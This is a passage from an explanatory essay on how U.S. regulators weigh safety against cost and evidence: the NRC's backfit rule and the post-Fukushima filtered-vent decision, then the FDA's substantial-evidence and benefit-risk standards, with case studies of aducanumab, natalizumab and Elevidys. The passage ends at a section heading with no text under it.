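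| Both changes | +$7.4 million | +$0.4 million |

The value of a person-rem made little difference because most of the filter's benefit was avoided property damage. In 2022 the NRC raised the value to a little over $5,000. At that value, the filter's benefits would come to about $1.8 million, still far below its cost.

The frequency of accidents mattered much more. Ten times the best estimate is 1 in 5,000 per reactor per year, which was plausible. By 2012 the world's power reactors had run for about 15,000 years in total, and at least five had suffered severe core damage: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl and three at Fukushima. That is about 1 in 3,000 per reactor per year, although the count mixes very different designs, and a single tsunami caused three of the five.

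The filter's estimated benefits also depended on the size of the release. The staff ran a pessimistic simulation in which the plant's water pool and sprays captured little of the radioactive material. Estimated economic losses were $33 billion, compared with $850 million in the burst-containment scenario. With the pessimistic figures for dose and property damage, and the best estimate of accident frequency, the filter's benefits come to nearly $15 million, close to its cost.

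### What the staff could not count

The staff recommended the filter anyway. The NRC's *Regulatory Analysis and Backfitting for the Consideration of Additional Requirements*, a longer study behind the same paper, concluded that the numbers depended too much on their assumptions to settle the matter, and that the filter was a cost-justified improvement once the staff considered unquantified factors.

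The most important of these was "defense in depth," the principle that a plant should have several barriers so that no single failure causes a disaster. The containment is supposed to work when everything else has failed, but in these reactors it was quite likely to fail once the fuel had melted. A filter would also let operators release pressure and explosive hydrogen early, with less risk of contaminating the surrounding area. Most other countries with these reactors had installed filters or planned to.

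These are good engineering reasons, but the staff could not put a dollar value on them, and on the best estimates these reasons had to justify more than 90 percent of the filter's cost. If unquantified factors can fill a gap that large, the cost test does little to constrain the agency. But without them, a decision worth hundreds of millions of dollars would have depended on an estimate of accident frequency that could easily have been wrong by a factor of ten.

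The commissioners voted four to one in March 2013 against the recommendation to order filters, according to Beyond Nuclear, a group that opposes nuclear power. Chairwoman Allison Macfarlane voted for the order. Three commissioners wanted to pursue filtering through rulemaking, which would take longer, and Kristine Svinicki opposed the order.

In June 2013 the NRC ordered the tougher vents without filters. It relied on both tiers, using adequate protection to justify a vent that helps prevent a meltdown and the cost test to justify making the vent work after one. The staff's best estimates put the tougher vent's benefits about $1.3 million below its costs, so unquantified factors apparently made up the difference, although they had not been enough to justify requiring filters.

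The industry argued that filters were the wrong priority. Two officials of the Nuclear Energy Institute, its trade association, told Power Magazine that the essential step after a meltdown was to pump water onto the molten fuel. Without water, the fuel could melt through the containment wall, and the radioactive material would escape without passing through the vent.

Later work by the NRC staff largely supported this argument. In a more detailed analysis, the staff estimated a lower frequency of core damage from a long power failure than the 2012 paper had. They also found that adding water would prevent the containment wall from melting through in a wide range of accidents, and would reduce health risks even without a filter. The Commission ended the rulemaking in August 2015 and has never required filters.

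### How the tier decided the outcome

If the NRC had found that adequate protection required filters, the $14.8 million shortfall would have been legally irrelevant. The agency would have had to order filters at all 31 reactors, at a total cost of about $500 million.

The staff chose not to invoke any of the exceptions but took no position on whether one could apply. They gave two main reasons for treating filters as an improvement. First, the NRC has traditionally used adequate protection to cover the accidents that a plant's design must withstand, some measures to prevent a meltdown, and emergency plans. It has seldom used it to require equipment that limits the damage after a meltdown. Second, the staff believed that evacuation and sheltering could keep the danger to public health very low.

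The second reason depends on what adequate protection covers. Evacuation saves people but not their land, and Fukushima forced many thousands of people from their homes. The staff left economic loss out of adequate protection and counted it only in the cost-benefit analysis, where they multiplied it by a small probability and compared it with the price of a filter. The case for filters would have been much stronger if the Commission had decided that adequate protection includes keeping land habitable. A staff proposal then before the Commission could have led toward that decision.

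So the most important decision was whether a protection was necessary or only desirable, and the NRC made it before anyone compared costs with benefits. The backfit rule specifies what the NRC must do once it has classified a change, but gives little guidance on how to classify it.

### Does the rule freeze old safety levels?

Critics can object that the rule takes the existing plant as its baseline, so the NRC must justify each proposed change from what the plant already has. The agency made this explicit for severe accidents in a 1980s policy statement, which said that operating plants needed no further regulatory action unless significant new safety information came to light, but that designers of new plants were expected to plan for such accidents from the outset. This makes economic sense because adding a feature to a design costs much less than adding it to a finished plant, but it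 also means that people living near an old plant may have less protection than those near a new one.

The cost test also becomes harder to pass as a plant ages, because a backfit produces benefits only over the plant's remaining life. With 10 years left instead of 25, the filter's benefits would fall by about half, while the installation cost would stay the same.

The Union of Concerned Scientists' *To Filter or Not to Filter, That is the Question* criticizes a different inconsistency. NRC rules require plants to filter the gases they release in normal operation and in the accidents they are designed to withstand, but not in worse accidents, when filtering would matter most. The group says Svinicki believed that such an accident required so long a chain of failures that it would never happen at an American reactor. Beyond Nuclear (2014) accused the agency of abandoning its responsibilities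 in order to protect a struggling industry.

The NRC defends the rule on the grounds that it makes regulation predictable. Allison and colleagues argue that a formal process keeps requirements stable and makes the best use of the agency's and the companies' limited resources. An owner invests billions of dollars in reliance on a license. If the staff could change what the license required whenever they had a better idea, lenders would charge more to cover the risk, and some plants might never be built.

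A cost test also forces the agency to set priorities. Money and engineering time that owners spend on filters can't go to backup power or flood barriers. The vent dispute is decent evidence for this defense of the test, because the delay gave the staff time to find that pumping in water would bring much of the filters' benefit. The evidence is not conclusive, since the finding came from the same kind of modeling whose uncertainty had led the staff to recommend filters. A filter would also still help in accidents where the water arrives but radioactive gas leaves through the vent.

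The NRC can raise the floor without considering cost, and it ordered the first round of vents that way within a year of Fukushima, so the charge that the rule freezes safety is too strong for the floor. The charge is more persuasive for improvements above the floor, because many small changes could each fail the test even though a designer starting from scratch would include all of them.

The rule hasn't fully protected companies either. In surveys from 1989 and 1990, plant owners complained that the NRC treated optional requests as requirements, and that filing a backfit claim risked making a company look uncooperative. Owners can formally appeal, but the NRC inspects a plant throughout its life and so has other ways to apply pressure.

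### The 2026 proposals

Executive Order 14300 directs the NRC to set "stringent thresholds" for when it may demand design changes once construction is underway. The NRC's response, in its July 2026 licensing package, covers plants built to a standard design the agency has already certified and plants using a reactor made under a manufacturing license, which approves a design for factory production. Separate provisions with a similar purpose to the backfit rule already protect these designs.

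Power Magazine's *NRC Proposes Landmark Reactor Licensing Overhaul* reports that the commissioners could no longer order a change to a certified design to increase standardization. The effect on safety looks modest. Keeping plants alike can help operators learn from one another's mistakes, but that is at most an indirect reason to alter a reactor during construction, and the agency could still act to ensure adequate protection.

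The package would also make it easier for companies to change their own designs. The NRC cites the Vogtle plant in Georgia, whose owner had to seek approval during construction for changes, some of which may not have mattered to safety. Under the proposal, a company that met specified criteria could depart from certain parts of the certified description without an exemption.

Another package, proposed in September, may affect existing plants more. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) lists among the package's aims an update to how the NRC sets new or revised requirements for existing facilities, which could include the backfit rule itself. Like the July package, it still appears to be pending.

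The NRC has considerable freedom to rewrite the upper tier. It could require larger safety gains before ordering an improvement, or give less weight to benefits it cannot quantify. It has much less freedom with the floor, because the 1987 decision rests on the Atomic Energy Act. Unless Congress amends the Act or a court reads it differently, the agency cannot make adequate protection depend on cost by issuing a new rule.

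## Approving a drug: "substantial evidence" that it works

The drug statute specifies the kind of evidence a company must produce but gives little detail about how well the drug has to work. The Atomic Energy Act, by contrast, sets a level of safety and leaves the NRC to decide what evidence will prove that it has been met.

Congress added this requirement in 1962. Before then, a company had to show only that a new drug was safe (*Pharmaceutical Manufacturers Ass'n v. Richardson*, U.S. District Court for the District of Delaware, 1970). Its application took effect automatically unless the FDA objected. Since 1962, a company has also had to prove that the drug works and wait for the FDA to approve it.

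The evidence must come from "adequate and well-controlled investigations" that would let qualified experts "fairly and responsibly" conclude that the drug does what its label claims. This definition is strict about the type of study but fairly lenient about how many experts the evidence must convince. According to the Fourth Circuit's *Hynson, Westcott & Dunning, Inc. v. Richardson* (1972), Congress replaced the word "preponderant" with the milder "substantial," which it understood to mean a responsible body of qualified opinion. So a drug can meet the standard while many experts still doubt that it works, as long as the disagreement is about adequate and well-controlled studies.

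### What makes a study "well-controlled"

Suppose 100 people with depression take a new pill and 50 of them feel better two months later. Some would have recovered anyway, some improved because they expected to, and some doctors may have seen improvement because they hoped for it. If 45 out of 100 similar patients also improve on a placebo, an inactive pill that looks the same, the drug accounts for about five of the 50 improvements.

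Section 314.126 of the FDA's regulations lists the features that let a study separate a drug's effect from these other influences. The study needs a clear objective, a planned method of analysis, a control group for comparison, and a way of choosing patients who really have the disease. Researchers must assign patients to groups without bias, usually at random, and keep expectations from affecting the results, usually by hiding who received the drug. They need a well-defined and reliable way to measure how patients respond.

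The control group can take a placebo, a different dose, an existing drug or nothing at all. Researchers can sometimes compare their patients with earlier ones instead, and the 1970 version of the regulation gave acute childhood leukemia as an example of a disease whose course was predictable enough for that. The FDA's *Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness for Human Drug and Biological Products* (2026) points out that if a new drug and an existing one perform equally well in a trial, they may both have worked or both have failed.

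A well-designed trial can also fail in practice. The FDA gives the example of a trial that measures how far patients walk in six minutes, but in which the drug's side effects reveal who is taking it. Patients who know they are on the drug may try harder.

### Refusing a hearing

The 1962 law also covered drugs already on sale, about 4,000 of which had reached the market under the old system. The FDA asked expert panels from the National Academy of Sciences to review them. The panels examined about 16,500 claims and found that 70 percent lacked substantial evidence. Only 434 drugs were effective for everything their makers claimed.

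Each maker could ask for a hearing before the FDA withdrew its drug's approval, and the FDA could not have held thousands of hearings. In 1970 it therefore issued detailed rules defining a well-controlled study, and limited hearings to companies that could offer at least some evidence meeting those rules.

Hynson, Westcott & Dunning sold Lutrexin, a drug for premature labor, threatened miscarriage and painful periods. The company gave the expert panel a list of published references, one unpublished study and a sample testimonial letter. It later sent the FDA more material, but the agency denied the company a hearing and withdrew the drug's approval.

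The U.S. Supreme Court's *Weinberger v. Hynson, Westcott & Dunning* (1973) upheld the FDA's procedure, under which the agency could refuse a hearing to a company that had plainly offered no evidence of the required kind. Justice Douglas's opinion (reproduced by FindLaw) said the hearings behind the 1962 law had shown Congress's concern that physicians' beliefs, "no matter how fervently held, are treacherous." An appeals court later called a hearing in such a case a "hollow ritual" in *American Cyanamid Company v. Food and Drug Administration* (reproduced by OpenJurist).

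Hynson got a hearing because a majority of the justices thought its submission was good enough to deserve one. The Court also limited the shortcut of denying a hearing to violations of precise rules, such as the requirement that a report include a summary of its methods of analysis. A company might be entitled to argue about whether researchers chose patients in a way that gave "adequate assurance" of their suitability, because that is a matter of judgment.

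Naming the kind of evidence in a statute lets a regulator reject an application that lacks the required study without first having to show that the product is bad.

### How large an effect?

The statute requires substantial evidence that a drug will have the effect "it purports or is represented to have," but sets no minimum size for that effect. Read literally, it would allow a drug that does almost nothing, if the manufacturer stated this on the label.

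A large trial can provide excellent evidence of an effect that few patients would care about. Suppose a drug lowers blood pressure by half a point, and patients' readings vary with a standard deviation of 10 points. With 100 patients in each group, the standard error of the difference is about 1.4 points, too large to reliably detect the effect. With 10,000 in each group, the standard error is 0.14 points. Half a point is then more than three standard errors from zero, and a drug with no effect would do that well only about once in 5,000 trials.

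The FDA fills the gap by requiring an effect that is, in its judgment, "clinically meaningful," and cites two appeals court decisions from the 1980s in support. It sets no numerical minimum, because how large the effect must be depends on what the trial measured. A small reduction in deaths may be worth having when a small reduction in blood pressure is not.

### The arithmetic of replication

The definition uses the plural "investigations," and the FDA long read it as calling for at least two successful trials. The statistical reason is that a useless drug is much less likely to pass two trials by luck than one. Researchers commonly set the threshold for success so that a useless drug has a 0.025 chance, or 1 in 40, of passing a trial by luck. If two trials are independent, its chance of passing both is 0.025 × 0.025, or 1 in 1,600.

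What a regulator really wants to know is how many of the drugs that pass are any good. That also depends on how many worked to begin with, and on the trial's power, which is the chance that it detects a real effect. Take 1,000 candidate drugs, of which 200 work, and trials with 90 percent power:

| | After one trial | After two trials |
|---|---|---|
| Effective drugs that pass | 180 | 162 |
| Useless drugs that pass | 20 | 0.5 |
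| Share of successes that are real | 90% | 99.7% |

After one trial, a tenth of the drugs that pass don't work. Nearly all of these fail the second trial, but so do 18 more drugs that work, almost one for every useless drug screened out. Companies can run another trial after an unlucky failure, though many won't.

How reliable a single successful trial is depends heavily on the share of candidate drugs that work. If half of all candidates work, 97 percent of those that succeed in a single trial do work. If only 5 percent work, the figure is about 65 percent, so about a third of the drugs a regulator approved on the basis of one trial would be ineffective.

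A single large trial could protect against lucky results as well as two ordinary trials do. If the FDA required a result that a useless drug would reach only 1 time in 1,600, a company would need about 1.9 times as many patients as in one ordinary trial to keep a 90 percent chance of detecting a drug that works. That is slightly fewer patients than two ordinary trials need, and fewer good drugs would fail.

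The better argument for two trials is that problems other than bad luck, such as a badly chosen measure or failed blinding, can produce a false success in a trial of any size. Two trials with the same design can share the same flaw, in which case the figure of 1 in 1,600 is much too optimistic. The FDA therefore considers that two trials with different designs may be more persuasive than an exact repeat.

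The calculation also assumes that the company ran only two trials. If it tests a useless drug in five trials, the chance that at least two succeed rises to about 1 in 170, so reviewers need to see the failed trials as well.

### From two trials to one

In 1997 Congress amended the definition of substantial evidence. The FDA may accept one adequate and well-controlled clinical investigation plus "confirmatory evidence" if it determines, "based on relevant science," that together they are enough to establish effectiveness. According to *Almost Half of All New Drug Approvals in 2018* (Brennan, 2019), the FDA's 1998 guidance generally limited reliance on one study to cases such as a meaningful effect on deaths or irreversible illness.

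Approvals based on a single study became much more common. In 2016, 20 percent of novel drugs were approved this way, according to RAPS (2023), a professional society for regulatory specialists. Brennan put the share at almost half for 2018. By 2022 it was 24 of 37 drugs, or about 65 percent, according to a count reported by Oregon State University. *Study tracks sharp drop in FDA approvals based on 2 pivotal trials* (Taylor, 2020) described a separate analysis, which found that the share of drugs with two or more pivotal trials, the main trials meant to support approval, had fallen by almost 30 percentage points in 20 years.

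Researchers counted in different ways, so the direction of the trend is more reliable than any one figure. Kaplan (2026), in *Changes in evidence used for FDA Novel Drug Approvals*, found that since 2017 approvals had most often been based on a single study, and worried about the strength of the evidence.

Two senior FDA officials made the change explicit in February 2026, when they announced in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that one trial with confirmatory evidence would now be the default (Prasad and Makary 2026, *One Pivotal Trial, the New Default Option for FDA Approval*). Vinay Prasad ran the FDA center that regulates vaccines and other biological products, and Martin Makary was the agency's commissioner.

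They accepted the arithmetic but argued that it applies when companies test substances they barely understand. They wrote that researchers today usually know how a drug acts and can watch it change the body's chemistry before they measure survival. In terms of the table, they think far more than 200 of the 1,000 candidates work. Their example is imatinib, a leukemia drug that the FDA approved in 2001 based on blood counts. Its effect later showed up in national death rates.

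Imatinib is a good example of what can happen when the biology is right, but we can't infer from it how often the biology is right. That varies by disease, and in some fields many plausible drugs have failed over the years.

Prasad and Makary also argued that a second trial cannot make up for a poor design, and that reviewers would examine one trial more closely than two. They put the cost of a pivotal trial at $30 million to $150 million. *One and Done*, by the law firm Gibson Dunn, gives a range of $50 million to $500 million for a second trial and says it adds two to four years. For patients with a fatal disease, that delay is the strongest argument for requiring only one trial.

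The article said the FDA might still ask for more trials if it is unclear how a drug works, or if the only trial measured a short-term or indirect outcome.

### The draft guidance of June 2026

Neither official stayed to carry out the policy. AJMC's *5 Key Regulatory Shifts From Makary's Era at the FDA* (2026) reported that news of Prasad's departure came in early March and that Makary had resigned by mid-May. The FDA still published its revised draft guidance in June.

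The draft describes two main ways to get approval with one trial. The first combines an ordinary well-controlled trial with *strong* confirmatory evidence, which the FDA generally expects to come from other well-controlled trials. For example, a company whose drug is already approved for a cancer that has resisted other treatment might run one new trial in patients who have had no treatment yet. The earlier trials then support the new one. Trials of similar drugs in the same class can sometimes serve as the confirmatory evidence instead.

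The second route is for companies without such evidence. Their single trial must be "highly persuasive", meaning that it is large enough to show an effect convincingly, measures an important outcome such as death or irreversible harm, has consistent results across other measures and groups of patients, and is missing little data. Early-phase research on how the drug works may then be enough to confirm the result.

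The draft notes that the usual threshold may be too weak for a single trial if the drug seemed unlikely to work beforehand, but it doesn't say how much stricter the threshold should be. In the example above, where 20 percent of candidates work, the threshold would have to be about 1 in 440 instead of 1 in 40 for 99 percent of the drugs that succeed in a single trial to actually work.

Early-phase research is weak confirmation, however. It is usually why the company thought the drug was worth a large trial, so any estimate of the drug's chances before the trial already includes it. Counting it again afterward would make the evidence look stronger than it is. The second route is sound only if the trial is persuasive almost on its own.

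For serious or rare diseases with no good treatment, the FDA may accept a looser threshold. It may also accept a single trial supported by evidence that the drug corrects a known genetic defect, or by records of how quickly patients decline without treatment. The draft still requires substantial evidence in all these cases.

Lawyers disagree somewhat about how much has changed. Latham & Watkins' *FDA Revises Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) concludes that the draft largely describes what the FDA was already doing, although a 2019 version called two trials more convincing than one and the new version does not. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Issues Revised Draft Guidance on Demonstrating Substantial Evidence of Effectiveness* (2026) suggests that the FDA may now have to justify asking for a second trial, whereas companies once had to justify leaving it out.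 The company would still have to prove that its drug works.

The guidance is not final. Comments closed on September 22, and Clinical Supply Leader's *The "Super-Pivotal" Trial And Clinical Supply* still described it as a draft on December 3, 2026.

### Objections to the new default

Much of the early criticism concerned how the FDA made the change. In *Experts react to FDA's shift to single pivotal trials for most drugs*, former senior officials told Al-Faruque (2026) that they were concerned about how the agency had developed and announced the policy. Worst Pills, Best Pills' *FDA Approval of New Drugs* (2026), from the consumer group Public Citizen, asked whether an opinion article was official policy or just the view of two people who might soon leave. The June draft partly answers that complaint.

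Public Citizen also accuses the FDA of inconsistency. In March 2026 the agency approved a wider use of leucovorin, for a rare disorder in which too little folate reaches the brain, based on published case reports and its own literature review. Over roughly the same period, it turned away about 20 drugs for rare diseases and told some companies to run long and costly studies. If the agency waives controlled trials for one drug and demands more of them for another, the number of trials its default policy requires matters less than who makes the decision.

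A one-trial standard also raises a legal question. In STAT's *FDA to lower number of trials required for approval of drugs*, Patricia Zettler, an expert on FDA law, said critics already thought the agency relied on single trials too often. Eva Temkin, a lawyer at Arnold & Porter, thought the law was so adaptable that it might allow a one-trial standard. The 1997 sentence requires the FDA to determine that the evidence is sufficient, which suggests a judgment about each drug. A default that leaves room for that judgment looks easier to defend in court than a rule that one trial is always enough.

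Relying on one trial also makes a company more vulnerable to accidents. Clinical Supply Leader gives a hypothetical example in which a supply failure, such as spoiled doses, has a 4 percent chance of ruining a trial's data. A company with one trial then has a 4 percent chance of losing all its trial data, while a company with two independent trials has a 0.16 percent chance.

European regulators have accepted a single trial since 2001 if its results are "exceptionally compelling," but in September 2026 their leaders argued against making one trial a "rigid, default position." Investment analysts quoted in BioSpace's *It's Official* called the American policy "more evolution than revolution."

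### Aducanumab: two trials that disagreed

Biogen's Alzheimer's drug aducanumab, which came before the new policy, is the best test of all this. It is an antibody that clears amyloid plaque, a protein deposit, from patients' brains. Biogen ran two trials with the same design, EMERGE and ENGAGE, each with about 1,600 patients. It stopped both in March 2019 because an interim analysis predicted failure. Later, with more data, the company announced that one had succeeded.

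The trials scored patients on an 18-point scale of dementia severity. In EMERGE, patients on the high dose declined by 0.39 points (22 percent) less over 18 months than patients on placebo. In ENGAGE, high-dose patients declined by 0.03 points more. The 95 percent confidence interval in ENGAGE ran from a benefit of 0.26 points to a harm of 0.33, which excludes the benefit seen in EMERGE.

One success and one failure are hard to interpret. Under the earlier assumptions, 36 of the 200 effective drugs would pass exactly one of two trials, and so would 39 of the 800 useless ones, so a drug with this result is about as likely to work as not. If only 5 percent of candidates work, which may be too high for Alzheimer's drugs at the time, the chance falls to about 16 percent. Averaging the two trials gives a benefit of 0.18 points, which narrowly misses the usual threshold.

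Biogen's explanation was that fewer ENGAGE patients had received the full dose for long enough, because the company changed the dosing rules during the trials. That could be true, but the company came up with it after seeing the results. In November 2020 the FDA asked its advisory committee of outside experts whether it was reasonable to treat EMERGE as the primary evidence that the drug worked. Ten members voted no and one was uncertain.

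The FDA approved the drug anyway in June 2021, using a different route called accelerated approval. This route lets the agency rely on a surrogate, an indirect measure that is "reasonably likely" to predict a benefit to patients, if the company then runs another trial to confirm the benefit. The surrogate was amyloid plaque, which the drug had clearly reduced in both trials. The FDA had not asked the committee about this route, and three members resigned in protest.

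Accelerated approval still requires substantial evidence, according to the FDA's 2026 draft, but the evidence only has to show an effect on the surrogate. The FDA could say that the statute was satisfied because two large controlled trials had consistent results on plaque, even though their results conflicted on memory and daily life, the outcomes patients cared about. The definition of substantial evidence controls the quality of the studies very well, but it gives much less protection if the agency can change which effect they have to prove.

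The case also shows why a second trial is useful. If Biogen had run only EMERGE, reviewers would have seen a modest success with a plausible biological explanation, and might well have accepted it under a one-trial default. The 2026 draft would let the FDA discount a success if another good trial had ruled out a meaningful effect, but that safeguard only works if someone has run another trial.

Medicare, the federal insurance program for older Americans, largely refused to pay for aducanumab outside clinical trials. Biogen discontinued the drug in 2024, before completing the confirmatory trial. By then lecanemab, another antibody that clears amyloid, had slowed decline by 27 percent in a large trial and won full approval. That result makes the FDA's reliance on plaque reduction look more reasonable than it did in 2021, though it doesn't show whether aducanumab worked.

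## Judging a drug safe: benefits against risks

A company must show that its drug is safe as well as effective, but Congress has never said how much harm makes a drug unsafe. The safety grounds for refusing a drug in the U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* are mostly about evidence. The FDA must refuse approval if the company did not run adequate tests "by all methods reasonably applicable," if the results show that the drug is unsafe or fail to show that it is safe, or if the agency has too little information to tell. Each ground refers to use under the conditions on the proposed label, so the same drug can be safe for one disease and unsafe for another.

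Because any drug can injure someone, the FDA treats a drug as safe if its benefits outweigh its risks for the patients described on the label. A cancer drug that killed 1 patient in 100 could be approved if the cancer usually killed within a year, but a headache pill that killed 1 in 10,000 would probably be rejected. The safety case therefore includes proof that the drug works, since even a small risk is unacceptable if the drug has no benefit.

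### Laetrile and the terminally ill

In 1975, terminally ill cancer patients and their spouses sued for access to Laetrile, an unapproved drug related to a compound in fruit kernels. A federal judge found it nontoxic and effective in proper doses, and ordered the government to let one patient buy limited amounts. The appeals court held that the terms "safety" and "effectiveness" had no reasonable application to people who would die of cancer regardless of treatment. It allowed injections under a doctor's supervision, but not pills.

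The Supreme Court unanimously reversed that decision in *United States v. Rutherford* (1979). Justice Marshall, writing for the Court, found no exception for dying patients in the statute or its history. For them, as for anyone else, a drug is unsafe if the possibility of benefit does not offset its "potential for inflicting death or physical injury." He noted that the appeals court had itself ruled out pills, apparently because of evidence that Laetrile was toxic when swallowed, so it evidently accepted that a drug could be unsafe for dying patients.

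Marshall's strongest point was that a patient who gives up chemotherapy for a worthless pill can die as a result, even if the pill is only sugar. Doctors also testified that they could not accurately identify a patient as terminal until after death, so an exemption for the terminally ill would have reached some people whom ordinary treatment could save. The exemption would also have covered every drug, not just Laetrile, and earlier sellers had offered cancer patients colored floodlamps and a paste of glycerin and Limburger cheese as treatments.

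These arguments don't fully justify denying a drug to a patient who has exhausted every treatment and understands the odds. Marshall left that question to Congress, and pointed out that patients could still take experimental drugs in approved trials. In 2018 Congress passed the Right to Try Act, which lets some people with life-threatening diseases seek drugs that have completed only an initial safety trial.

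The Court relied partly on deference to the FDA's long-standing practice, and that deference might count for less since *Loper Bright*. The Court's reading of the text and history would support the same result without deference.

### The benefit-risk framework

In 2012 Congress told the FDA to adopt a "structured risk-benefit assessment framework" for new drugs, but specified that this did not change the criteria for approval. The framework therefore governs how the agency reasons and explains its decisions, not how safe a drug must be.

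The framework is a grid, which the FDA's *Benefit-Risk Assessment for New Drug and Biological Products* (2023) sets out in nonbinding guidance. It has four rows:

- The condition: how serious the disease is, and which of its effects matter most to patients.
- Current treatments: how well they work, and whom they fail.
- Benefit: how large the drug's effect is, how long it lasts, and who gets it.
- Risk and its management: how severe, frequent and reversible the harms are, and whether warnings, monitoring or restricted distribution could reduce them.

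For each row, reviewers record the evidence and its uncertainties in one column and their conclusions and reasons in the other. They then weigh the rows together in an overall conclusion.

The upper rows affect how much harm the FDA will accept in the bottom one. The agency tolerates more risk, and more uncertainty about risk, when a disease is serious and patients have no good treatment. It tolerates less when safer drugs exist or when healthy people would take the drug to prevent a disease.

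### Natalizumab

The FDA approved natalizumab, sold as Tysabri, for multiple sclerosis in November 2004. It relied on one year of results from two trials that were planned to last two years. In February 2005 the manufacturer, Biogen Idec, reported that two trial patients had developed progressive multifocal leukoencephalopathy (PML), a brain infection caused by a common, normally dormant virus. The company suspended sales and the FDA halted the trials. About 7,000 patients had received the drug commercially by then. When Biogen Idec re-examined people from its earlier trials, it found a third case, in a patient with Crohn's disease, a bowel disorder.

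The FDA had to decide in 2006 whether to let the drug return. The grid did not exist yet, but the FDA's *Peripheral and Central Nervous System (PCNS) Advisory Committee Briefing Document* (2006) covers the same ground. Relias Media's *Natalizumab in Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis* summarizes the published results of the main trial, in which 627 patients took natalizumab and 315 took a placebo. Together with the FDA's final decision, these sources fill the grid as follows:

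| | Evidence and uncertainties | Conclusions and reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Condition | About 300,000 Americans had multiple sclerosis, typically diagnosed between 20 and 40. About half of those with the relapsing form entered a steady decline within 10 years, but many patients had mild disease. | Serious enough for some patients to justify a dangerous drug |
| Current treatments | The usual first drugs cut relapses by about 30 percent. Some patients kept relapsing or could not tolerate them. | Some patients needed another option |
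| Benefit | Natalizumab cut relapses by 68 percent over one year. Over two years, disability worsened in 17 percent of patients, against 29 percent on placebo. | About twice the effect of the usual drugs on relapses, and a modest effect on disability |
| Risk and its management | Three people among about 3,000 developed PML, all after taking other drugs that affect the immune system. Nobody knew the risk from natalizumab alone or from long use, or whether monitoring would help. | Acceptable for a limited group, under strict conditions |

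Three cases among 3,000 patients is a rate of 1 in 1,000. A later review, *Natalizumab treatment for multiple sclerosis*, gives a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.2 to 2.8 per 1,000 for patients who had received an average of about 18 monthly doses. If 1,000 people took the drug for two years, about 120 would avoid a worsening of disability and about one would get PML, which was almost always fatal or severely disabling.

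At a public meeting in March 2006, patients who knew the drug could kill them asked the FDA's advisory committee to bring it back. The committee unanimously supported its return. Temple, a senior FDA official, called the patients' testimony powerful in his presentation *Uncertainty in Benefit and Risk* (2014).

The FDA agreed in June 2006, with conditions. Patients could take natalizumab only on its own, and generally only if other drugs had not worked or had caused intolerable side effects. The label carried a boxed warning, the agency's most prominent kind. According to the FDA's *Questions and Answers on Natalizumab (marketed as Tysabri)*, only registered doctors, pharmacies and infusion centers could handle the drug, and only for patients who had enrolled in the program and agreed to its terms. Each patient needed a brain scan before starting, then check-ups at three months, six months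 and every six months after that. Biogen also had to follow 5,000 patients for five years.

### How the estimate held up

The FDA had underestimated the frequency of PML. In 2008 two patients in Europe developed it while taking natalizumab alone, so the ban on combining drugs had not removed the danger. By June 2015 there had been 566 cases, and *Neuroimaging of Natalizumab Complications in Multiple Sclerosis* gives an overall rate of 3.96 per 1,000. That is about four times the 2006 estimate and well above its confidence interval.

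The interval accounted for chance in a small sample, but not for patients taking the drug much longer than they had in the trials. The FDA knew about this limitation. The first two patients had taken natalizumab for 28 and 36 months, and few others had taken it that long. One neurologist told Psychiatric Times in 2006 that the true rate "could be more; it could be less."

PML also turned out to be less deadly than the agency had feared. *Risk Acceptance in Multiple Sclerosis Patients on Natalizumab Treatment* reports that it may kill 20 percent of those who get it and seriously disable 40 percent of the survivors, which together make up about half of all cases. At the 2015 rate of PML, about 2 patients in 1,000 would die or be seriously disabled, compared with about 1 in 1,000 under the 2006 assumptions. The decision to bring the drug back still looks right on those figures.

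Later research also separated patients by risk. People without antibodies to the virus have a risk of about 0.07 per 1,000, according to *Monoclonal Antibodies in the Treatment of Relapsing Multiple Sclerosis*. For people who have the antibodies and have previously taken drugs that suppress the immune system, the risk is about 27 per 1,000 over six years. An average of 4 per 1,000 describes neither group well. By 2014 patients could also choose among three new oral drugs, and Temple expected fewer of them to need natalizumab. A drug can thus become harder to justify when the alternatives improve, even without new findings about the drug itself.

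Premarket trials often can't detect a harm this rare. When the FDA first approved natalizumab, 1,617 people with multiple sclerosis had taken it in studies. If each had a 1 in 1,000 chance of PML, there was a 20 percent chance that none would get it. A company would need about 3,000 patients to have a 95 percent chance of seeing at least one case. The required "adequate tests" cannot rule out such harms, so the FDA depends heavily on what it learns after approval.

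### Elevidys

The FDA faced a similar decision in 2025 over Elevidys, a gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, an inherited muscle-wasting disease that mostly affects boys. Two boys who could no longer walk died of acute liver failure after treatment. The manufacturer, Sarepta Therapeutics, stopped supplying the therapy for such patients after the FDA publicized the deaths in June.

On November 14, 2025, the FDA approved a label that restricts Elevidys to patients aged four or older who can still walk. The label also adds a boxed warning and advises weekly liver tests for at least three months. Use in patients who cannot walk is "no longer licensed," according to the FDA (2025) safety notice. The agency could remove this group from the label without taking the whole product off the market.

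This outcome would have been hard to predict from the grid. Boys who can no longer walk have more advanced disease and fewer options, which would normally lead the FDA to accept more risk. But both deaths occurred in that group, and the evidence of benefit there was weaker. The drug had only accelerated approval for these boys, granted in 2024 based on an indirect measure, but full approval for boys who could walk. In its November announcements, the agency described the liver injuries in some detail but did not explain how it weighed them against the benefit to the boys who lost access.

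Sarepta must now follow about 200 treated patients for at least a year. Even if none died of liver failure, the true risk of such a death could be as high as 1.5 percent at the 95 percent confidence level. The study should give a better estimate of nonfatal liver injuries, which are presumably more common. Elevidys remains on sale, though *Sarepta, in search of a turnaround, taps ex-AbbVie exec Severino as CEO* (Fidler, 2026) reported declining sales and emerging competition.

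### Prediction and court review

A benefit-risk standard can cover drugs for a fatal childhood disease and for a mild headache without Congress writing a rule for either. But a company can't work out in advance whether its drug will pass, because the FDA's guidance lists dozens of considerations without weighting them, and their importance depends on the application. A company can best protect itself by consulting the agency before the final trials, when the company can still change the dose, the choice of patients or the number of people it will study. The FDA encourages such meetings, but its advice can change as data arrive.

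A judge can check that the FDA considered the relevant evidence and explained its decision, but no legal rule determines how many prevented relapses justify one brain infection. The drug statute's appeal procedure lets an applicant challenge a refusal or withdrawal, but patients who wanted to challenge an approval would have to sue under more general law.

The grid may help a little here, because a court can examine the reasons reviewers must write down for each row, and a missing row would be easy to spot. It does not help much when two competent reviewers agree on every row but disagree about whether the benefits outweigh the risks.

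### Who bears the risk

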